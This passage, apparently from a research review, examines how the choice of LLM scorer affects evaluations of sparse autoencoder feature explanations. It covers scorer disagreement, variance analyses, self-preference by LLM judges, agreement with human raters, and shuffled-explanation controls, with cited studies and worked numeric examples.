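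Chen changed the texts and kept the scorer, so the experiment provides a baseline for disagreement between scorers but doesn't measure it. If Gemini and Llama each used their own small set of texts and chose different winners for 27% of these features, their choices would differ no more than Jev's do when its texts change. Using the same texts for both scorers would remove some of the noise, and using four times as many texts would halve the standard error.

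Rerunning a scorer on identical inputs can change which candidate ranks first. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a judge that rated eight attempts at converting each of 39 tables, then repeated the ratings twice. All three ratings matched for 69% of the attempts, but the set of top-rated attempts stayed the same for only 41% of the tables, because a small change in rating can create or break a tie at the top. A pipeline that keeps the best of many candidate explanations faces the same risk if its scorer varies between runs.

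*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected explanations by Llama, GPT and Gemini models for 16,384 SAE features. It treats agreement among the three as a sign that an explanation is reliable. It also looks for agreement among three evaluation metrics, but Llama is the only scorer model, so if Llama misreads an explanation, all three metrics can be wrong together. Scoring these existing explanations with GPT and Gemini too would show how often the families give the top score to different explanations.

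### Ranking methods by their average scores

Averaging scores over many features removes much of the noise. Fuzzing scores like those of Paulo and colleagues have a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the average over 250 features has a standard error of $0.13/\sqrt{250}$, or about 0.008. Two scorers can therefore disagree about many individual features and still rank explainers or SAEs in the same order.

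Two benchmarks outside interpretability found that judge models agree more closely on how models rank than on ratings of single answers. In *TriPhysBench* (2026), which tests models' understanding of the physical world, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.5 rated the same 2,460 answers from six models. Their ratings of single answers correlated at 0.81 to 0.88, depending on which model had answered, but their average ratings put the six models in the same order. *RuleTrek* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with rules, compared its GPT judge with GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlations were 0.90 to 0.93 for single submissions and 0.96 to 0.99 for the rankings of models.

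*Agent Seer* (2026) is a counter-example. Gemini and Qwen judges rated about 380 conversations in which a model used software tools, sorted into seven groups by the tools involved. The judges' rankings of the groups correlated at 0.86 for how well the model called the tools, but at only 0.46 for how coherent the conversation was, and the judges disagreed about which group was the least coherent. With only seven groups, a few changes in rank can greatly lower the correlation. Still, the judges agreed less on the vaguer criterion, as DeepSeek and GPT did on the Functional score.

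Averaging can't remove errors that consistently favour one method. Let the average score of method $m$ with scorer $s$ be

$$M(m, s) = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the method's advantage across scorers, $\beta_s$ is the scorer's general leniency, and $\gamma_{ms}$ is anything extra that this scorer gives this method. The difference between methods A and B with scorer $s$ is

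$$(\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{As} - \gamma_{Bs})$$

A scorer's general leniency affects A's and B's scores equally, so only the $\gamma$ terms can change their order. If A leads by 0.03 with one scorer, a second scorer reverses the order if its $\gamma$ terms favour B by more than 0.03 relative to the first scorer's. Testing more features doesn't help, because the same bias recurs across features and a larger sample only makes the wrong ranking more statistically certain.

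There is little evidence on how large $\gamma$ is for feature explanations. Automated explanations still beat human ones when Transluce changed its simulator, but Li and colleagues' trained simulator and prompted judge ranked several sources of explanations differently. Many comparisons of SAEs don't address the question. For example, *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, uses GPT-4o mini as its only scorer for a version of detection.

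The details of that test can make $\gamma$ larger. Each feature has four texts chosen for their activation and ten random ones. If the score is the plain share of correct answers, and none of the random texts activates the feature, it equals

$$S = \frac{4h + 10(1 - f)}{14}$$

where $h$ is the hit rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. A scorer that always answers "no" gets 0.71, and false alarms count for much more than they do in balanced accuracy. With the invented rates for the strict and lenient scorers, both would now prefer the narrow explanation, but by 0.04 with the strict scorer and 0.24 with the lenient one. An SAE that tends to have broad explanations could therefore fall well behind if a more lenient model replaced GPT-4o mini.

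### What outweighs the design of the SAE?

van der Ben and colleagues measured how much several other choices affect scores. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score across conditions. They call values below 0.5 poor and those from 0.75 up good. A low ICC doesn't necessarily mean the order of the features changed. If three features score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in one condition and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in another, the order is the same, but the ICC is only 0.6 because every score fell by 0.2.

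They therefore also compared the lists of the $k$ highest-scoring features. The overlap of lists $A$ and $B$ is the number of features on both, divided by the number on either:

$$J_k = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two top-ten lists with two features in common share 2 of their 18 distinct features, an overlap of 0.11. That is more than five times the overlap expected from lists picked at random from 250 features, which is about 0.02.

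The ICCs for Pythia-160M were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

For every metric except fuzzing, changing the texts affected the scores far more than changing the explainer did. Each new draw of texts also led to a new explanation, but the texts alone can have a large effect. For one feature, five draws produced nearly identical explanations and a detection score of 0.65 every time, while the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

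van der Ben and colleagues then divided the variance among the choices they had studied. On Pythia-160M, the design of the SAE accounted for at most 2%, compared with 24% to 60% for the collection of texts and 11% to 63% for the draw. (For the draw in simulation, the main text gives the 59% quoted earlier, but the full table gives 50%.) On Apertus-8B, a larger open model from Switzerland, the design's share reached 15% for detection, still well below the 46% for the collection of texts.

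A comparison of SAEs can be meaningful even if differences between them account for a small share of the variance in scores. The variance shares describe single scores, and averaging removes much of their noise. The largest difference between designs on Pythia-160M, a Cohen's $d$ of 0.44 in simulation, is about five standard errors with 250 features per design.

However, even the average simulation score over about 240 features varied between draws, from −0.12 in one to 0.52 in another. If the program had chosen texts independently for each feature, these averages should have differed by only a few hundredths, so something must have affected all the features at once. For example, the program may have chosen texts from the same positions in every feature's list, in which case the results overstate how much ordinary sampling luck matters. The simulation test was also unusual because the published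 prompt asks for one number per text instead of one per token.

Gemini Flash scored every explanation in these experiments, and van der Ben and colleagues list the choice of scorer among the factors they did not study. It is therefore unknown whether replacing Gemini with Llama would change the scores more than replacing the SAE does, or whether it would change which design ranks first. Measuring the scorer's share of the variance would answer only the first question, because a scorer that lowers every score by 0.1 adds variance without changing the ranking. Testing whether the ranking changes would require at least two scorers to score every design's explanations on the same texts.

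## Do models give higher scores to explanations from their own family?

No published experiment appears to have directly measured whether models give higher scores to feature explanations from their own family. Language models often favour their own output when they rate other kinds of text, but a study with tighter controls found a much smaller effect than earlier studies had. Existing comparisons of explainers show no clear advantage for the scorer's own family in tests that check the scorer's answers against real activations.

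### Why one scorer can't reveal self-preference

Self-preference is the extra score a scorer gives to explanations from its own model or family, beyond what their quality earns. Suppose model families P and Q each explain the same features, and each then scores both sets of explanations on the same texts. These average scores are invented:

| | P's explanations | Q's explanations | P's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
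| Scorer P | 0.80 | 0.74 | +0.06 |
| Scorer Q | 0.75 | 0.77 | −0.02 |

A researcher with only scorer P would see P's explanations score 0.06 higher, but couldn't tell how much of that gap came from better explanations and how much from self-preference. Using both scorers on P's explanations alone wouldn't separate the two either, because P's higher score (0.80 against 0.75) might only mean that P is a more lenient scorer.

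All four scores together say more. Let $q$ be the true lead of P's explanations in quality, and let $b_P$ and $b_Q$ be the bonuses that the two scorers give their own families. Then $q + b_P = 0.06$ and $q - b_Q = -0.02$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the total bonus:

$$b_P + b_Q = S_{PP} - S_{QP} - S_{PQ} + S_{QQ} = 0.08$$

The first letter under each $S$ is the explainer and the second is the scorer. Statisticians call this quantity an interaction, because it measures how much the difference between explainers depends on the scorer. A scorer's general leniency cancels out, since it raises both scores in that scorer's row.

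If the two bonuses are equal, each family adds 0.04 to the scores of its own explanations, and P's explanations are better by 0.02. But the four scores are also consistent with P adding 0.08 and Q adding nothing, in which case P's explanations are worse by 0.02. A scorer from a third family could help, because its scores would estimate $q$ if it favoured neither family.

Even a clear interaction doesn't prove that a scorer favours explanations because they come from its own family. In the earlier invented example, a strict scorer gave 0.74 to a narrow explanation and 0.80 to a broad one, while a lenient scorer gave them 0.87 and 0.75. If the strict scorer's family happened to write broad explanations and the lenient scorer's family narrow ones, the total bonus would be 0.18. If the styles were reversed, it would be −0.18. With only two families, self-preference can't be distinguished from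 a chance match between how a family writes and how strictly it scores.

### Judges that favour their own text

Most of the evidence comes from models that rate summaries or answers to questions. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, with neither labelled. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, because swapping the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89%.

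The experiment used a crossed design, in which each model judged its own summaries and the others'. If two models judge quality the same way, the chances they give their own summaries of being better should add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 60% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5 should give its own a 40% chance. For every pair of models in the experiment, the total was above 100%, so at least one model in each pair favoured its own summaries.

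The effect was weaker when the models rated one summary at a time from 1 to 5, which is closer to how a judge rates a feature explanation. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still showed signs of self-preference, but Llama 2 gave similar ratings to summaries from every source.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those by other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their accuracy above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly in proportion. The researchers also labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection or for Llama 2. The researchers say the correlation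 doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

A model might also favour its own text because the wording is familiar. *UDA* (2025), which proposes a way to correct biased judges, suggests that a model's internal probabilities may favour familiar styles of writing. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges with a panel of outside models and found that both an answer's style and the judge's later training influence self-preference. Familiar wording matters more than recognition when asking whether judges favour their own family. Related models often share training data, so a judge that favours predictable wording would probably also favour text from related models, even if it couldn't identify which model wrote it.

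Not every model has this bias, and some underrate their own output. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated the bias statistically and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output. Older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B rated its own output too low. The Llama and Mistral models showed no preference for their families. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, *UDA* found that judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above the ratings that other judges gave those answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues, who found that judges following a rubric did favour their own family.

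### Does a better model deserve its own high marks?

Some of this apparent bias may be accurate judgment. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may rate its own text above another model's because its own text is better. The first studies used summaries and conversations, which have no correct answer to check the ratings against.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where a program can check the answers. Each of eleven judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven models. Judges that were better at the tasks chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82, and those choices were usually correct. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem for which only one of the two answers was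 correct, it was right 96.6% of the time.

That figure doesn't rule out self-preference, because a strong model's answers are mostly correct, and it would be right most of the time even if it always chose its own. The cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right are more informative. In these cases, Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger judges made this mistake at a higher rate than weaker ones, though they gave fewer wrong answers overall.

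But a judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to spot the correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and kept the better answer it was competing against. The difference between the two results is

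$$\Delta s = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer. If a judge is merely confused by hard questions, $\Delta s$ should be about zero.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier papers with this control, which removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results lost statistical significance. On a reading test, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33.5% of the vote on average, and other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more.

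Some bias remained, especially on open-ended requests, where a panel of three other models decided which answer was worse. In the Qwen2.5 family, the remaining preference was about zero for the two smallest models, 4.9 points for the 7B model, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B. If that trend holds for other families, today's larger scorers could have more self-preference than these averages indicate. The control may also hide a preference for the whole family. If the substitute answer comes from another model in the judge's family, subtracting its result removes any bonus the judge gives to both answers.

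### How much of this carries over to feature explanations?

Judging explanations with a rubric is similar to the tasks in these studies, because nothing in the procedure corrects a score that is too high. The same bias could therefore affect a pipeline in which GPT-4o writes an explanation and rates it in the same reply.

Simulation, detection and fuzzing are different because the scorer never rates the explanation. If a bias toward an explanation makes the scorer answer "yes" to an extra 5% of both activating and non-activating texts, its hit rate and false alarm rate rise equally and its balanced accuracy stays the same. Adding a constant to every prediction in a simulation doesn't change the score either.

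Kim and colleagues rely on this argument in DECODE, where Llama scores explanations by Llama, GPT and Gemini. They acknowledge that a model may favour its own explanations when it scores them, but expect classification tasks to reduce the problem. That seems right if the model simply prefers its own text, but it could still score that text higher because it understands it better.

A scorer from the same family as the explainer may infer the details that an explanation omits. Puri and colleagues describe a tendency that could have this effect. When a feature responds to a concept in one language, a model may name the language only if it isn't English. Suppose a feature is active only on English greetings and the explanation is "greetings". A scorer with the same tendency would interpret this as English greetings and predict that the feature is inactive on "bonjour". A scorer without it would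 wrongly predict that the feature is active. The first scorer would give the explanation a higher score because its predictions are more accurate.

Whether that bonus is justified depends on who will use the explanation. If people also read "greetings" as English greetings, the second scorer has misinterpreted the word and its score is too low. If they don't, the first scorer's higher score reflects a habit shared within its model family that doesn't help them. The check against real activations doesn't distinguish these cases.

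In an experiment by van der Ben and colleagues, Gemini Flash scored explanations paraphrased either by Gemini Flash itself or by GPT-4o mini. If Gemini read its own wording more reliably, a feature's scores should have been more consistent across Gemini's paraphrases. The intraclass correlation, which measures that consistency, was higher with Gemini's paraphrases for purity (0.65 against 0.46) and simulation (0.86 against 0.80), but lower for detection (0.82 against 0.87) and fuzzing (0.24 against 0.33). The confidence intervals overlap for all four.

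The paper also reports that Gemini's paraphrases kept the ten highest-scoring features more stable on every metric, but that comparison seems to contain a mistake. The figures for Gemini's paraphrases are identical to the paper's Apertus-8B results, while those for GPT-4o mini's appear to come from Pythia-160M. With the Pythia results for both, GPT-4o mini's paraphrases are more stable in fuzzing. Consistency is also only indirect evidence of self-preference, since a scorer could consistently give another model's paraphrases slightly lower scores.

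### Llama as the scorer of Llama, Claude and human explanations

Several papers compare explainers from different families using a single scorer. None of them can separate self-preference from explanation quality, but if scorers strongly favored explainers from their own family, the results of at least one paper would probably show it.

Paulo and colleagues used Llama 70B to score explanations by Llama 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people. The median scores in fuzzing and detection differed by at most 0.01, and the human explanations scored highest in simulation. In the summarisation experiment, by contrast, every judge favoured its own text most strongly when comparing it with human text.

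Equal scores don't prove the bonus is zero. If Claude's explanations were better by 0.04 and Llama added 0.04 to its own explanations' scores, the two would score the same. The prompts were developed with Llama, which may also have made Claude's explanations worse.

The same paper contains three of the four scores needed for a 2 by 2 comparison, since Claude also scored Llama's explanations, but it lacks Claude's scores for its own explanations. Given the other three, the missing scores should have a median of about 0.75 in fuzzing and 0.73 in detection if there is no self-preference. Higher medians would be a sign of self-preference, though these estimates are rough because medians don't add the way averages do.

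### GPT-4o mini as the evaluator in FADE

Puri and colleagues compared six explainers in FADE, with GPT-4o mini as the evaluator. These are the results for the four strongest:

| Explainer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 |

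The evaluator has a different job in each test. For clarity, it reads the explanation and writes new texts that should activate the feature. The program runs these through the network and compares their activations with those of ordinary texts:

$$\text{Clarity} = |2 \cdot \text{AUC} - 1|$$

Here AUC is the probability that a text written by the evaluator activates the feature more strongly than an ordinary text does. For responsiveness and purity, the evaluator only rates existing texts. Faithfulness measures how much changing the feature's activation can make the network write about the concept, as rated by the evaluator.

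GPT-4o mini's explanations beat Llama 70B's only on clarity. The two sets tie on responsiveness and purity, and Llama's are slightly ahead on faithfulness. This is consistent with GPT-4o mini being especially good at turning its own descriptions into examples. Writing a text from a short description depends far more on the writer's habits than checking whether an existing text fits, so a shared idea of what a phrase usually means could help more with writing.

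The same pattern could have other causes. GPT-4o mini may write more specific explanations, which would raise clarity scores more than scores on the other metrics. Puri and colleagues also refined their explanation prompt using FADE's results, and GPT-4o mini is FADE's default evaluator, so the prompt may suit GPT models. The Llama 70B model was a compressed version, which may have made its explanations worse. The gap is also small, since clarity scores of 0.58 and 0.54 correspond to AUCs of 0.79 and 0.77.

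GPT-4o leads on clarity, responsiveness and purity, but it is also the most capable explainer in the comparison. Having Llama 70B write the test texts would better show whether the GPT models' lead on clarity depends on the evaluator.

### Gemini Flash as the scorer of Gemini and GPT explanations

Van der Ben and colleagues compared Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini as explainers. Gemini Flash was almost certainly also the scorer. The main text says it scored everything, and the detailed description of this experiment, the section on scoring prompts and the list of limitations all agree. However, the overview of experiments in the appendix describes the scorer as a "different model", which would suggest that neither explainer did the scoring. If Gemini Flash favoured its own explanations, the averages should be biased towards Gemini.

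| Network and metric | Gemini Flash's explanations | GPT-4o mini's explanations | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, simulation | 0.740 | 0.753 | −0.013 |
| Pythia-160M, detection | 0.643 | 0.637 | +0.006 |
| Pythia-160M, fuzzing | 0.555 | 0.550 | +0.005 |
| Pythia-160M, purity | 0.621 | 0.615 | +0.006 |
| Apertus-8B, simulation | 0.672 | 0.709 | −0.037 |
| Apertus-8B, detection | 0.617 | 0.623 | −0.006 |
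| Apertus-8B, fuzzing | 0.520 | 0.525 | −0.005 |
| Apertus-8B, purity | 0.564 | 0.589 | −0.025 |

Models don't give higher scores to explanations from their own family. Gemini's explanations score higher in three of the eight comparisons, by at most 0.006, and GPT-4o mini's score higher in the other five. Only the gaps in simulation and purity on Apertus-8B reach about two standard errors, and GPT-4o mini's explanations score higher in both.

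GPT-4o mini tends to write longer explanations, which may have helped it. When the researchers limited both explainers to ten words, simulation scores fell for both on Apertus-8B but hardly changed on Pythia-160M. An advantage from length could therefore hide some self-preference on Apertus-8B, but it explains the near-ties on Pythia-160M less convincingly.

These results also make it more likely that GPT-4o mini's good results in FADE at least partly reflect the quality of its explanations, since its explanations still score well with a scorer from another developer. But the two papers studied different networks, and van der Ben and colleagues did not measure clarity, the one metric on which GPT-4o mini beat Llama 70B.

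If Llama and Gemini each added 0.04 to the scores of their own explanations in fuzzing and detection, Claude's explanations would have to be about 0.04 better than Llama's, and GPT-4o mini's about 0.04 better than Gemini's. Both could be true, but that would be quite a coincidence. A bonus of 0.01 or 0.02 would be much easier to miss.

### What a direct measurement would take

Kim and colleagues already have the explanations needed for a crossed design. Adding GPT and Gemini as scorers would complete a 3 by 3 table of explainer and scorer families and give an estimate of self-preference for each pair of families.

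A sample of 1,000 features would probably be enough. If fuzzing scores have a standard deviation of about 0.13, as the figures from Paulo and colleagues suggest, the total bonus for two families would have a standard error of about 0.008, or less if the scorers' errors on the same feature are positively correlated. A total bonus of 0.02 would then be just about detectable. The two new scorers would have to score 6,000 explanations between them. Based on the prices Paulo and colleagues give for detection with 100 texts per feature, that would cost about $35 for scorers priced like Llama 70B and $330 for scorers priced like Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

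*Who Judges Matters* uses two further methods that would help to identify the cause. Its judges score only other models' answers, some from their own family and some from outside it, so recognising their own text can't explain any preference that remains. It also records the probability each judge assigns to the wording of each answer. If a scorer's preference for its own family disappeared after controlling for that probability, familiar wording would be the likely cause.

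## Is the scorer that gives higher scores the more accurate one?

A scorer that gives higher scores is not necessarily more accurate. It can score higher because it interprets explanations better, or because it is better at predicting where a feature is active without using them. In an extreme case, Chen's middle-token rule for fuzzing tests ignores the explanation and still scores higher than the language models. Replacing a very small scorer with a medium-sized one probably removes errors, but there is little evidence on whether moving to the most capable scorers does too.

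### Three standards of accuracy

A scorer's job is to measure the explanation, not just to predict activations. An accurate scorer gives an explanation the score it deserves, which could mean any of these:

- The score an ordinary person would get by making the predictions from the explanation. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* adopts this standard when it requires a simulator to be "human aligned".
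- The score an ideal reader would get by using all the information in the explanation.
- The score the intended users would get, whether they are programmers, doctors or other language models.

These standards can conflict even for a fairly plain explanation. One of Paulo and colleagues' explanations describes web addresses "containing query parameters", the extra details at the end of some addresses, such as "?id=5". Suppose a detection test has 50 activating texts, all with such an address, and 50 non-activating texts, of which 25 contain an address without query parameters and 25 contain no address. A reader who doesn't know the term might accept any web address, and so accept all the activating texts and half of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. A reader who knows the term gets 1.00.

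If most people don't know the term, the explanation deserves 0.75 by the ordinary-person standard and 1.00 by the ideal-reader standard. It also deserves 1.00 by the intended-user standard if the users are web developers. A small model that has never learned the term would give the right score by the ordinary-person standard, and a larger model would score the explanation too high.

A more worrying possibility is that explanations contain wording that only models can decode. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. That is reassuring about the explanations GPT-4 wrote in 2023. The risk is greater in a pipeline like Transluce's, because keeping the highest-scoring candidate favors any wording that raises the score, whether or not people understand it.

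Some neurons may have no explanation that meets the ordinary-person standard. Bills and colleagues point out that a neuron could represent a concept that people don't understand or have no words for. A model might still make good predictions from a clumsy description of that concept.

Vague wording causes a different problem. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examined neurons that GPT-4 had scored as well explained. Read literally, the explanations had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, so 36% of the texts that fitted an explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the activating texts did not fit. The paper considers a stricter form of English for explanations, but argues that readers would need special training to use it, and that a programming language might serve them better. A program has one correct reading, so a trained user and an ideal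 reader would arrive at the same score.

### How closely do scorers agree with people?

To find the scorer closest to human readers, researchers have to compare several scorers with people on the same explanations. Bills and colleagues hired contractors to write and evaluate explanations, and found through human evaluation that larger simulators were better but still worse than people. So in 2023 even the best simulator could probably have improved by both the ordinary-person and the ideal-reader standards.

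Most later studies compare people with only one scorer. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations on about 700 texts, with at least five texts per explanation, and averaged the four-step ratings for each explanation. The averages had these Spearman correlations with the automated scores:

| Test | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
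| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

Surprisal scoring measures how much an explanation helps a model predict the words of the text itself.

These correlations compare tests rather than scorers. With 81 explanations, the difference between 0.69 and 0.60 could also be due to chance. Rating is also a different task from predicting. If the raters saw only activating texts, a very broad explanation could have fitted all of them and received a high rating, even though it would produce many false positives in detection.

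The two researchers who rated 40 features for Liu and colleagues had experience with SAEs and did not see the automated ratings or each other's. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with each other, compared with 0.81 and 0.78 with DeepSeek's. The researchers made the same pass decision on 37 features, and DeepSeek agreed with one of them on 38 and with the other on 37. DeepSeek therefore agreed with the researchers nearly as closely as they agreed with each other. But the researchers were judging plausibility and did not have to predict activations from the explanations.

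Having people do the scorer's task is a better test of the ordinary-person standard. *RouterInterp* (2026) explains how a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, chooses those parts. Two people and a model scorer independently labeled each example yes or no. The scorer agreed with the people about as often as the two people agreed with each other, though the study was small.

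*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares its judge model with three graduate students on 100 features. The model and the students each read a feature description and picked the matching set of texts from three. A statistical test then left out one student at a time and checked whether the model matched the other two about as well as the left-out student did. The model passed all three comparisons, with an allowance of 0.15 in its favour.

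High agreement on individual answers doesn't guarantee similar scores. For *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which proposes a way to train SAEs, three people repeated the explainer and judge steps on 30 features and made 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini matched 97.3% of the human predictions, but its feature scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.74 with the human scores. Each feature had only 15 predictions, so one different answer could noticeably change its score. If most of the texts didn't activate the feature, as in SAEBench's version of detection, many of the matches were also easy.

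A judge model can also be far more lenient than people. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-235B-Thinking and a panel of three psychologists each decided which of 723 candidate features were valid. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists 138, with 103 in common. The model found about three quarters of the features that the psychologists accepted, but they rejected 64% of its choices. The model's count of valid features was about twice as high as the psychologists' and, by their standard, less accurate.

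Agreement between model judges and humans varies with what they rate. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used two model judges and two human annotators to rate explanations of circuits, which are groups of network parts that perform a task together. It compared the lower model score with the lower human score using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Agreement was 0.86 on the accuracy of the task and 0.75 on the quality of the description, but only 0.48 on the soundness of the plan for checking the explanation. The human annotators also agreed less with each other about the plan.

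Some newer evidence on several scorers comes from a neighbouring field. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compared models with people as raters of explanations for product recommendations, and found that larger models tended to agree more with people. Grok came closest to the human ratings. Claude had a similar rank correlation with them, but a Mistral model matched their actual values more closely than Claude did.

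The study also shows a weakness of using people as the standard. Human raters preferred explanations whose claims about the user and the system could not have been correct, while the models preferred explanations based on the user's actual history. People can be convinced by an explanation they cannot check, so preference and plausibility ratings are weaker evidence about a feature explanation than predictions are.

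### Why isn't agreement with a larger model enough?

Human labels are expensive, so researchers sometimes use a larger model as the reference, as FADE did with GPT-4o. *C$^{2}$R* also used GPT-5 to rescore each method it compared, and the correlations with GPT-5-mini's scores were all above 0.81. This shows that the two models gave similar scores, but not that either model's scores are accurate, because two models from the same developer can make the same mistakes.

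Suppose a large model gives the same answer as people on 90 of 100 texts. Small model A agrees with the large model on 95 texts, including the 10 where the large model differs from people. Small model B agrees with the large model on only 85 texts, but it gives the same answer as people on those 10. If the large model were the reference, A would look much better than B, even though A matches people on 85 texts and B on 95.

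*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that models can agree for reasons unrelated to the explanations. The simulators used various kinds of explanation to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that sorts biographies by profession. Three simulators from different developers gave the same answer about 85% of the time. But the answers were often the same without any explanation, which suggests that the models agreed largely because they tended to identify the same profession as correct.

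### Guessing without the explanation

In these experiments, the classifier was wrong about half of the test texts, so a simulator that always named the correct class would have scored 0.5. On several datasets, simulators given only the task and the class names scored above 0.7, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without an explanation. This is presumably because the same texts misled both models.

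The quality of the explanations sometimes made no difference to the score. For a classifier choosing between dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another with "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both methods scored 0.712 on average. These explanations describe a classifier's decisions rather than a single feature, but a scorer of feature explanations can guess in the same way.

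A shuffled-explanation control helps to separate guessing from reading. Suppose two scorers get these average detection scores on the same explanations and texts. The numbers are invented:

| | Real explanations | Shuffled explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer X | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Scorer Y | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

X gives higher scores than Y, but it gets 0.60 even with another feature's explanation, perhaps because it accepts texts with unusual words. Y is at chance without the right explanation, so its scores depend more on the explanation.

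The gain can understate how well a scorer uses explanations if the scorer also guesses well when they are shuffled. Suppose the right explanation settles the answer for half of the texts, and two scorers are equally good at using it, each getting 90% of those texts right. On the other half, each is as accurate as it is with shuffled explanations. A scorer that is 0.60 accurate with shuffled explanations then gets $(0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.75$, a gain of 0.15. One that is 0.50 accurate gets 0.70, a gain of 0.20. The better guesser gains less because it would have got more of the answers right anyway. The difference of 0.06 between X and Y is therefore only weak evidence that Y uses explanations better.

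Testing with shuffled explanations can also fail to detect guessing. A scorer that strictly follows a wrong explanation may reject every text and get a balanced accuracy of 0.50, even if it could have guessed better.

An explanation can also produce a large gain without being good. Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so simulators could no longer rely on the names. The highest scores then went to explanations that revealed which class each label stood for but nothing about how the classifier worked.

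Even so, the gain can rule out guessing as the reason for a higher score. On the GPT-2 XL neurons, Jev averaged 0.197 with the real explanations and, as Chen reports, 0.017 with shuffled ones, a gain of 0.180. GPT-4 averaged 0.160 with the real explanations, so its gain is smaller than Jev's unless its score with shuffled explanations is below −0.02. The explanations probably did improve Jev's predictions more than GPT-4's, though Chen did not test whether Jev's predictions resemble a person's.

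### The case for the higher score

A weak scorer can give a good explanation a low score because it misinterprets the explanation or can't follow the instructions. If a larger scorer makes fewer such mistakes, its higher scores are also more accurate. Bills and colleagues' human evaluations suggest this, and so do the intruder tests, in which Llama 8B's scores had the lowest correlation with human scores (0.64) and Claude's the highest (0.84). Poché and colleagues warn about guessing but still recommend using several simulators and favouring the better models.

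Paulo and colleagues' results also suggest that guessing explains little of the difference between Llama 8B and Llama 70B. With random explanations, the median fuzzing score was 0.51. If Llama 70B also scored 0.51 with random explanations, and Llama 8B was exactly at chance, guessing accounts for only about 0.01 of the 0.06 difference between their scores. This estimate could be too low if the random explanations suppressed guesses that the scorers would otherwise have made.

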